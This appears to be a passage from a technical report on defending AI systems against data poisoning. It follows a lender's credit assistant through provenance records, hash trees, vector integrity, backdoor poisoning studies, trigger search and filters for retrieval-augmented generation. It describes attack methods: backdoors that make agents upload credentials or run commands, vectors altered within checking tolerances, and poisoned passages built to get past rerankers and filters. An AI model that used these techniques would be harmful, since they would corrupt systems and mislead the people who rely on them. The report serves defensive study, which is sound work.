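| Expiry | When the product is withdrawn | After 90 days, unless an officer renews it |

The source field should name the party that supplied the data as well as the address. *RAGtrap*, by Kapelinski and Kreutz, describes a system for removing everything that a compromised source supplied, and gives the example of two pages on one hijacked website. The lender would want to find both pages, even though their addresses differ. The system's record for each passage also includes a hash, a time, the results of automatic checks and a signature. The record has no fields for permitted uses or expiry, which would have mattered most for the broker's sheet.

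Such records need little computing time or storage. In RAGtrap, signing takes 55.7 microseconds and a record takes up 575 bytes, so the lender's 200,000 passages would need about 11 seconds and 115 megabytes. Patil estimates 384 bytes and 6 milliseconds per document, with most of the time spent cleaning the text, although the prototype only simulates its signatures. Either way, the reviewers' time will cost the lender much more than the records.

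An entry in agent memory can list a parent that it wasn't derived from. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes records that each contain a hash of their parent. Altering or removing a parent breaks the chain, but anyone can create a new record that names a parent which never authorised the connection. The assistant could save a lesson that waives income checks and list the genuine income policy as its parent. To prevent this, the surrounding software should fill in the parent field from what the agent read, and a reviewer should still check whether the lesson follows from that material.

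A poor record often looks complete. If every document is listed as admitted by "system", or hundreds of documents share one import time and upload account, the fields are filled in but useless for an investigation.

Suppliers and buyers also need a common format. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials, a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's components, among the available tools. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes related efforts. C2PA, a standard for photos, video and audio, binds a file to its capture device and editing history. In-toto attaches a signed statement to each step of a software build, and SLSA defines levels of assurance for such evidence. Patil applies ideas from C2PA and SLSA to documents. These formats seem better developed for origin and processing steps than for permitted uses and expiry, so a buyer may have to add those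 terms by contract. An inventory that lists the 50,000 loan files as a single component would also not reveal a change to a hundred of them unless it included a hash of the whole set.

### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Its hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key, who alone can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

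The lender could sign every record separately, but this leaves two gaps. Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that a signed record still passes the check if someone attaches it to a different passage, so the software must also hash the passage and compare the result with the hash in the record. Separate signatures also don't reveal when someone deletes a passage together with its record, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

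A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, covers the whole store with one value. Suppose the store holds eight passages and the third is the income policy. The software hashes each passage to get $h_1$ to $h_8$. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value, the root $R$, remains. With $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining, the steps above the third passage are

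$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad R = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$$

To prove that the income policy belongs to the store, the lender supplies the passage and three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. An auditor hashes the passage to get $h_3$, works up through the three equations and compares the result with $R$. The auditor does not need to see the other seven passages.

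Each doubling of the store adds one hash to the proof. A proof in a store of 200,000 passages takes 18 hashes, because 17 doublings cover only 131,072 passages and 18 cover 262,144. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 576 bytes.

If someone changes "must" to "need not" in the income policy, $h_3$ changes, which also changes $h_{34}$, $h_{1234}$ and $R$. A database administrator could recompute the entire tree but could not sign the new root without the key. The lender should therefore sign each root together with its date, a version number and the number of entries, and keep the key away from the people who run the database.

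What goes into each hash determines which changes it can detect. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), which seals audio recordings in the same way, includes the recording's identifier and each segment's position, so nobody can move a genuine segment unnoticed. For the lender, this would reveal whether an exception had been moved to the wrong rule. RAGtrap hashes the exact bytes, so even an extra space changes the result. RAGShield cleans the text first, which tolerates harmless reformatting but also misses later changes to hidden characters. The safest rule is to hash exactly the text that the model will read.

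A signed root does not by itself expose a rollback to last year's backup, because the old root also has a valid signature and matches every passage in the backup. Only someone who knows that a newer root exists can detect the rollback, so a copy of the latest root must be kept where the administrator cannot change it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's knowledge packs use version numbers that can only increase and a log that outsiders can inspect. The log can also expose an operator who shows different histories to different people, if they compare what they received.

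D-RAG's blockchain does something similar by giving many parties a copy. For a single lender, sending the signed root to the supplier and an outside auditor every night would probably be enough. If the lender signs a new root every night, even when nothing has changed, a root more than a day old suggests that something may be wrong.

### Binding the vectors to the text

Reviewers read text, but the search compares vectors, so someone can hide the income policy from officers by altering only its vector. In Wanger's survey of seven widely used vector stores, none checked the integrity of vectors by default.

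Wanger's remedy, VectorPin, signs a hash of the vector together with a hash of its source text and the name of the embedding model. Any later change to the vector invalidates the signature. Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin fails if an attacker has the signing key or gets a malicious vector signed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study the second case. Their knowledge packs come with ready-made vectors, because computing vectors for 950 passages took about 29 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost computer. A dishonest publisher can therefore pair harmless text with vectors that steer the search, and sign both.

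The obvious check is to compute the vectors again. But different hardware gives slightly different results, so the checker has to allow some deviation, and an attacker can use that allowance. Suppose a question's vector is 30 degrees from the genuine policy and 31 degrees from the nearest other passage. If the checker accepts deviations of up to 2 degrees, the attacker can turn the other passage's vector to within 29 degrees of the question, and it ranks first. In general, with $\theta_g$ for the angle to the genuine passage, $\theta_c$ for the angle to its nearest competitor and $a$ for the allowance, a question is exposed when

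$$\theta_c - \theta_g < a$$

An operator can use this to measure the exposure without staging an attack, using honest vectors and a log of past questions. In the tests, an allowance as small as rounding noise exposed up to 5.5% of questions, or at most 1.2% without exact duplicates. A looser allowance, set to accept vectors from a compressed version of the embedding model, exposed 98% to 100%. An attack within that looser allowance cut correct answers on the Raspberry Pi from 75% to 39%.

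Many vector stores also compress their vectors, so a checker has to allow even larger differences. In one compressed index of 57,638 documents, all the altered vectors passed the check, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the targeted questions. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis solve this by having the checker compute its own compressed codes, compare them with the stored ones and replace the stored ones with its own. Their check accepted every unaltered vector in their samples on three kinds of computer. On the Raspberry Pi, running it slowed the language model by 23% to 31%.

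The lender has an easier option. Because its passages arrive as documents, it can refuse ready-made vectors and compute its own from the approved text. Each hash in the tree should then cover the passage, its stored vector and the version of the embedding model. To check the index, the lender can occasionally build a fresh one from the sealed text and run the same hundred questions on both. If the income policy ranks first in one set of results and is missing from the other, the lender should investigate.

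### Checking again at every use

A seal helps only if something checks it. A nightly check of the whole store is simple, but the assistant could rely on an altered passage for a day. Checking each passage when the search selects it prevents this and takes little computation, only a few hashes and a signature. Because this check cannot detect a missing passage, the lender also needs the nightly one.

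*MutMem* (2026), a design for agent memory, checks every record before the agent can recall it. It verifies the signature, hash and version, and checks that the signer's key has not been revoked. If it cannot verify the evidence, the recall fails. Blocking the recall is safer than continuing with a warning, but it also lets an attacker suppress a record by damaging it. After a failed check, the assistant should decline the question and alert someone. If it silently dropped the genuine income policy, it would answer from whatever remained, perhaps the broker's sheet.

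*MutMem* also seals the ordered list of recalled records under a hash-tree root, so an investigator can later see what the agent received. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes signed answer receipts that an auditor could verify, but its speed and cost figures are targets, not measurements.

Mindstone's recorded talk *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)* describes a method that likewise connects each answer to its evidence. Every passage gets a cryptographic code that makes it traceable, and the system can decline to answer if someone has tampered with the passage. The speaker hopes this will stop 58% to 60% of attacks and gives no measured costs. The method catches only changes made after the system has recorded a passage, so it misses content that was false from the start. A valid receipt also proves only that a passage was in the store, and the search may still have missed a better one.

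### Where admission control fails

If a reviewer misses the broker's paragraph, the record will still correctly name the broker and the reviewer, and the tree will protect the false paragraph just as it protects the genuine policy. Permitted uses offer some protection, because the assistant could refuse to take a lending rule from a document approved only for product terms. To do that, the software has to recognise that the text is a lending rule, which is a detection problem.

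A corrupted insider is harder to stop. When Patil tested signatures without the content checks, insiders succeeded in 8% of attempts. Insiders who knew the defence succeeded in 11%, the same rate as with no defence. Requiring several approvals makes an attack harder. With ten experts and D-RAG's 70% rule, an attacker needs seven votes, which can come from careless experts as well as dishonest ones. But the same rule lets any four experts block a genuine correction, and a small lender may not have ten people who understand its credit policy.

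Live web search has no admission step, because the assistant reads a page seconds after finding it, before anyone could review it. The lender can restrict the search to approved websites, which leaves source grading as the main control, and it can stop web content from entering memory without review. It can also save a copy of each page with its address, retrieval time and hash, because a website may show different text to the next visitor. The copy helps an investigator afterwards but does not protect the officer who has already read the answer. For questions about its own lending rules, the lender has little reason to let the assistant search the web.

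## Finding poisoned training data

A developer who trains on the open web cannot review every page before adding it to the dataset, and someone who reviews loan files can miss a false one. Developers therefore have to look for poisoned data in the finished dataset, or for its effects in the trained model. How hard this is depends largely on how much poisoned data an attack needs.

### How little poison is enough

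Most research on this question concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. For example, a contractor who labels files for the credit assistant could add some in which every applicant uses the same accountancy firm and gets a loan, whatever their income. The firm's name could then become a trigger.

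*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents a poisoning attack takes. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models, including some of the smaller ones on half or twice the usual amount of text.

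The team detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

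The result covers only backdoors that Anthropic describes as simple and "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

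A more harmful behaviour seems to need much more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents of up to 4 billion parameters to run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of ordinary file path appeared in a request. The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents, though these were shorter than those in the earlier study, averaging about 200 tokens rather than 1,680. Increasing the number to 2,500, which gave slightly more text than the earlier study's 250, had little effect. In a single training run with a rarer trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts.

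The file-path attack became serious when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. The largest agent then produced the command in 50.9% of individual attempts. For 92.7% of prompts, it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The backdoor survived three further stages of clean training. Larger models were more vulnerable.

Poisoning a model through fine-tuning takes fewer examples, but it can still take more than a few hundred. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 versions of an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. No version trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, and it became common from about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor. Clean examples helped to hide it, because agents trained on more poisoned than clean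 examples often attacked without the trigger too.

These counts are not safety thresholds. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, depending on which examples they used. A study that picks its poisoned examples at random can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

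Developers also can't count on later training to remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, switched off a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. The same kind of training had almost no effect on the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted at the earlier pre-training stage.

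### Why a percentage is the wrong measure

A quality rule that limits the percentage of errors would not stop these attacks. The 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset made up this share of its tokens:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

A rule that 99.9% of the text must be sound would allow 260 million bad tokens, enough for about 155,000 such documents. Random checks would hardly help either. If the dataset had 260 million documents, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

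Even in a dataset as small as the lender's 50,000 files, 250 false files are only 0.5% and 1,000 are 2%, so the dataset would pass the Chinese standard's 96% threshold in either case. Article 10 of the AI Act sets no percentage, but a supplier who turns "free of errors" into an acceptable error rate would create the same problem.

Percentages do make sense for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. The results roughly followed

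$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the data. Under standard smooth assumptions $a$ would be 2, so halving the share of bad text would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. Still, the formula means that less bad text does less damage, so a percentage limit can protect a model's overall quality. A rule against backdoors has to refer to the number of poisoned examples instead, and to what the developer did to find them.

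### Checking sources and duplicates

The simplest search needs only the data and a record of where they came from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied what existing filters let through. They simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages and followed it through an openly published data pipeline. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that planted text reaches the training set is therefore

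$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Other developers' filters may let more or less through.

Removing duplicate documents made no difference in this test. Anthropic lists removing repeated text among the steps it may use to prepare its pre-training data, which should catch an attacker who posts the same page many times. It is much less effective against the same comment posted on thousands of different pages, or against the documents in Hu and colleagues' attack, which varied in topic and style.

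Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They did not measure how much poison these methods would catch, though the methods seem sensible. They found that having a model rewrite the training text removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

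Source checks should work much better for the lender, because every genuine loan file has a matching application in the lending system. Any files the contractor invented would have no match, and any decisions it changed would differ from the originals. A program can compare all 50,000 files this way, but it can't find a bad approval that an officer really made, because the file and the original would agree.

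### Looking for outliers inside the model

A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Texts processed in similar ways produce similar lists, so poisoned examples may stand out. Two methods from 2018, which Pallakonda and colleagues include among existing defences, use this idea. Activation clustering takes the examples that share a label, groups them by the similarity of their lists, and flags any small, separate group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the lists vary most and flags the examples furthest along it. Both methods need the training data and access to the model's internal computations.

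The supplier could run all the approved applications through the fine-tuned model and look for a small group that stands apart from the rest. Files that mention the accountancy firm might form such a group, but so might files for sound loans to farmers. When poison is this rare, even a good detector can flag more sound files than poisoned ones.

Recent detection methods work well when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes backdoors that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers into separate features, to distinguish prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. They chose the features using the known trigger, so a supplier who doesn't know the trigger cannot choose them the same way.

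A poisoned model's internals may also look ordinary. In the models studied in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. They compared the ten heads most involved in recognising a trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language, and the overlap they report corresponds to between three and six shared heads. The model uses many of the same components for a backdoor of this kind as for legitimate work, so an inspector could not spot and remove the backdoor as a separate part.

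### Tracing an output to its training examples

If the assistant has already given a suspicious answer, the supplier can ask which training files contributed to it. The classic tool is the influence function, which researchers brought to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how the model's loss (its error) on an output $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

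Each gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the parameters, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to those parameters. If $z'$ is the suspicious answer, a strongly negative value means the file $z$ made that answer more likely. The calculation requires the training data, the model's parameters and a lot of computation, since $H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a language model.

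*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence to shortlist examples before anyone has seen a bad output. It measures each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the top 20% to a second filter based on meaning. For the lender, that would be 10,000 files. The method is designed for summarisation models, where poisoned examples bias summaries in general. It seems less suitable for finding a backdoor, which may have almost no effect on clean documents.

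Starting from a bad output can work much better. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), researchers poisoned 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then searched for them using a prompt that triggered the backdoor. Their method uses the model's internal representations, and nearly 100% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Other gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. But 5% is a large share of poisoned data, and the researchers already had a prompt that exposed the problem.

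An influence score is also only an estimate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such scores only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting the examples. Before blaming a contractor's files for a bad approval, the supplier should retrain without them and check whether the assistant still makes the same approval.

### Searching a trained model for triggers

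Often the training data is not available to inspect. The credit assistant's supplier fine-tuned another company's model and cannot see the data that model was originally trained on. If the supplier has the model's weights, it can search them for hidden triggers.

In February 2026, Microsoft published research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner lets the model generate text freely, because the model may repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests that premise on a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, so free generation alone gives a very weak signal.

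The auditor can also try out candidate triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. They tried about 24,000 words and word fragments on about 150 prompts each, so a full search takes about 3.6 million model runs. In 14 of 28 test settings, the real trigger caused the unwanted behaviour more often than any other candidate.

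That result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers added the real trigger to the candidate list themselves. Three methods that built their own candidates never found the trigger. They produced generic jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. In one model, 97% of random candidates changed a safety label, so ranking them was pointless, although a model whose labels change that easily would be suspicious anyway.

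An auditor may not always need the exact trigger. One of these models learned to react to phrases for Joe Biden and also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger, so an auditor who tries only similar phrases could miss the poisoning.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, the models had only a few hundred million parameters, and an attacker who knew the method could push the trigger out of first place. An auditor could still run such a check before spending money on millions of test prompts.

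If every search fails, the operator can still watch what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other software, before they run. It caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks. Standard alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned agents from clean ones.

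### Training on separate partitions

Levine and Feizi's partitioned training, in which separately trained models vote on each answer, is meant to limit the damage from poisoned data without finding it. On images of handwritten digits, it guaranteed that at least half of the answers would not change if an attacker added more than 500 images to the training data. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, the same guarantee held for only nine added images.

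The main difficulty is the number of groups required. Under the voting bound, 250 added files could corrupt 250 groups, so even a unanimous vote is safe only with at least 501 groups. With that many groups, each of the lender's models would learn from only about 100 files. Each model trained on the 260-billion-token dataset would get about 519 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of 26 million parameters rather than 13 billion. Probably no one would accept that loss of ability.

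The guarantee may be too pessimistic, because it treats a group as compromised if it contains even one poisoned file. If 1,000 poisoned files were spread evenly over 50 groups, each group would hold only 20, far fewer than the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed. But that figure comes from one attack on one model, so a supplier could not base a guarantee on it.

Grouping files by source looks more practical. Suppose five contractors each label 10,000 loan files, and the supplier trains a separate model on each contractor's work and decides by majority vote. If all five models would otherwise give the right answer, two dishonest contractors can't change the result, however many of their files they falsify. The supplier must make sure no contractor can change another's files. All five models start from the same general-purpose model, so a backdoor in it would affect every vote.

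The methods differ most in what the searcher must have.

| Method | What it needs | Measured performance | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and duplicate checks | The data and a trusted record of their origin | Removing duplicates did not stop planted comments (Graf and colleagues) | False entries from a genuine source |
| Outliers in representations | The data and the model's internals | Almost perfect separation with a known trigger (*LLM Forensics*) | Poison that the model processes like ordinary text |
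| Tracing outputs | The data, the parameters and a bad output | Nearly 100% precision with 5% poison (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*) | Behaviour that nobody has noticed |
| Trigger search | The parameters and usually a suspected behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, with the trigger on the list (Hughes and colleagues) | Triggers that are situations or subjects, not words |
| Partitioned training | Control over training | Guarantees against nine to over 500 added images, depending on the dataset | Poison in a shared starting model |

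The supplier should probably start by matching every loan file to its original application, because this covers the whole dataset and requires no knowledge of the attack. Searching for triggers makes more sense for the underlying general-purpose model, where the supplier has little else to examine.

### Protest and accident

Some people poison data because they object to companies collecting their work without permission. Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, lets artists make subtle changes to their images that mislead models trained on them. Other tools trap web crawlers in endless pages of meaningless text. A website's owner may have every right to publish nonsense, but a developer who trains on it has the same technical problem as with any other poisoned data.

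Random nonsense mainly lowers a model's general quality, so protesters would have to supply a large share of the training text to do much harm. A group that repeated one false association could need far fewer documents. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving out sites whose owners have asked not to be crawled, which also removes much of the reason for protest.

Unwanted data can also get in by accident. A common example is benchmark contamination, where the answers to a test end up in the training data and the model scores better than it should. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says some leakage is inevitable despite filtering, because public tests draw on widely copied material. One check it describes compares the model's solution to a programming task with the official one and scores how likely the model is to have memorised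 the official one.

Suppose the credit assistant's supplier has 2,000 test files, and 500 of them are also in the training set. If the assistant has memorized those 500 and gets 80% of the others right, it scores 85%. The lender would overestimate how well the assistant handles new applications. Comparing the hashes of the test and training files would reveal exact copies. If someone had reformatted a file or corrected a typo, though, the supplier would have to compare the contents of the applications.

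## Finding poisoned passages in a retrieval store

A poisoned passage stays readable in the store, unlike a poisoned training file, which is absorbed into a model's parameters. The passage also has no effect until the search puts it into a prompt. The lender can therefore catch the broker's paragraph when it enters the store, when the search selects it, or when the model forms an answer from it.

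### Being selected and being believed

For an attack to succeed, the search has to select the false passage and the model has to follow it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{selected}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{selected})$$

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how often a RAG system retrieves a false passage and how often it then adopts the wrong answer. The test used 921 questions, GPT-5-mini and a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, to which Korn added one false passage per question. Some stated a plausible wrong answer in the style of an encyclopedia. An ordinary RAG system retrieved these for about 61.5% of questions and adopted the wrong answer in 52.1% of those cases, or about 32% overall. Passages from a published attack, promoting the same wrong answers, were retrieved in nearly every search and succeeded 83% of the time. Korn attributes 18 points of the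 50-point difference to better retrieval and 32 to more persuasive wording.

Poisoned passages leave traces both in how they get retrieved and in how they change the answer. A passage written to rank first for a question tends to be suspiciously similar to that question, and several passages with the same target tend to be similar to each other. A passage that changes the answer usually contradicts the genuine passages or what the model learned in training, and the model has to give it a lot of weight.

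Most research on such attacks builds on *PoisonedRAG* (2024). Its attacker knows the target question and can add texts to the store, but in one version of the attack has no access to the system's models. With five texts added per question to a store of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. As Korn points out, the system in the original tests retrieved only five passages, so the attacker could fill the whole prompt. Those tests show that a model tends to accept the claims in its prompt when the prompt contains nothing else. They are weaker evidence about the lender's case, in which the prompt also contained the genuine policy.

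### Newer models, rerankers and designs

False passages still work against newer models, but success rates vary widely. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports 15 attempts on each of several models, with seven successes against GPT-5.3, nine against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 against Llama 4. With so few attempts, the difference between the first two means little, but Llama 4 seems more vulnerable.

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) used 700 multiple-choice questions to study ordinary errors in a retrieval store, not deliberate attacks. With accurate passages, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 99.7% correctly and the open model Qwen3-32B answered 100%. When the search could find only passages with a false answer, Opus fell to about 75% and Qwen to about 30%. Both did better with no passages, when Opus scored 78.6% and Qwen 83.1%. A model's own knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists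 false passages. When about four-fifths of the retrieved passages were corrupted in some way and the rest were sound, Opus answered 95% correctly.

The lender should probably expect less resistance than this, because the questions came from a public test whose answers the models had probably seen in training, while no model has learned the lender's internal policy. However, none of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

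Many commercial systems also have a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one only on unpoisoned documents. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with answers in Wikipedia. It also raised accuracy without an attack from 33.4% to 37.4%. But when the researchers designed poisoned passages to get past the reranker, the success rate returned to 72.2%. That attacker had access to the reranker, which is realistic if the operator uses a public one. Without access, the attacker still succeeded 63% of the time.

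A system's overall design can matter more than any single filter. Korn ran the published attack against four designs, all with GPT-5-mini. Each design's rate below counts only questions that design answered correctly without an attack.

| Design | How it works | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | One search, ten passages, one answer | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Agentic RAG | The model decides what to search for and when to stop | 43.8% | 92.4% |
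| Debate | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then discuss | 45.5% | 56.6% |
| Recursive | The model writes code to inspect and compare about 2,600 passages | 24.4% | 91.5% |

The recursive design did best, but Korn could not separate the effect of better reasoning from that of dilution, since one false passage is easier to outweigh among 2,600 than among ten. The recursive design took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for ordinary RAG and 11 for the agentic design, which a loan officer might accept. However, 63% of the agentic design's wrong answers repeated phrases typical of the attack, such as "outdated", compared with 34% for ordinary RAG. Additional searches seem to help more against a simple falsehood than against a persuasive one.

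### When a passage enters the store

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, look for groups of passages that are too similar to one another. Their program scans the whole store before anyone uses it:

1. The program connects each document to the ten others with the most similar vectors.
2. From a sample of these connections, the program calculates the average similarity $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of spread. It keeps only connections with a similarity above $\mu + 2.5\sigma$.
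3. It flags every group of three or more documents that are all still connected to each other.

Removing the flagged documents cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 97% to 6% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. The program wrongly flagged 4% of the clean documents in HotpotQA and 1.8% in Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues found that removing these clean documents barely affected the answers, because other documents contained the same facts.

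The lender's library doesn't have that redundancy. Product sheets share a lot of standard wording, so the program might flag dozens of genuine ones, and if it deleted a policy that appears only once, the library would have no other copy. The program would miss the broker's paragraph, because a single passage cannot form a group of three. An attacker can also avoid making passages alike by adapting each one to the search system separately. Against a version of PoisonedRAG that does this, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the poisoned documents in Natural Questions.

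Detectors that check each document on its own did worse on these attacks. DataSentinel, which looks for hidden instructions, missed 99.2% of the ordinary PoisonedRAG documents in Natural Questions, presumably because they contain a false claim but no command. PromptGuard caught most of them but also flagged 35.9% of the unpoisoned documents.

Filters that use perplexity to flag odd wording have a similar problem. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls them largely ineffective against fluently written poisoned passages. The review also describes comparing new material with authoritative sources, as RAGShield does. At the lender, that comparison could have shown a reviewer the broker's sentence alongside the approved rule it contradicts.

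### When the search selects a passage

At this stage, a detector knows the question and has only a few passages to check. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place a filter with three steps between the search and the model:

1. A second embedding model, different from the one behind the search, sorts the 50 retrieved passages into three groups by similarity. The filter keeps the largest group.
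2. The filter compares the opening words of each remaining passage with the question and drops the passage if they are nearly the same.
3. A language model answers the question from memory and then judges each passage on its own. The filter drops a passage that strongly contradicts this answer, unless there is evidence of a legitimate update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

In the default setup, the third step runs only when the first two disagree. The researchers tested the filter with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, on 100 questions from each of three datasets. One of these datasets, MS MARCO, consists of search questions with web passages.

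| Dataset | Attack success without TRIS | Attack success with TRIS | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack with TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the second step, which on its own reduced attack success on Natural Questions to 4%. It worked because the poisoned passages in this test opened with the target question. When the attacker reworded the question, the passages ranked about as high as before, but the second step caught almost none of them. The reworded attack succeeded 45% of the time without a filter, 32% with the first two steps and 15% with all three. The third step added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

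The first step also removes many sound passages. In the test with reworded questions, it dropped an average of 17 passages per question, and only two or three of them were poisoned. By these figures, it discarded nearly a third of the sound passages. That may do no harm when 50 passages cover a popular topic, but the lender's assistant retrieves ten, and one of them may be the only statement of the rule. With only five passages, the grouping failed and attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

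Bin Munir and colleagues also tried ten questions about events after the model's training. The first two steps removed all 30 poisoned passages. The third step abstained on all ten questions, so it wrongly removed none of the 50 sound passages. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it also suggests that the third step would abstain on the lender's own rules, which were not in the model's training data, and so would not protect the answers that matter most.

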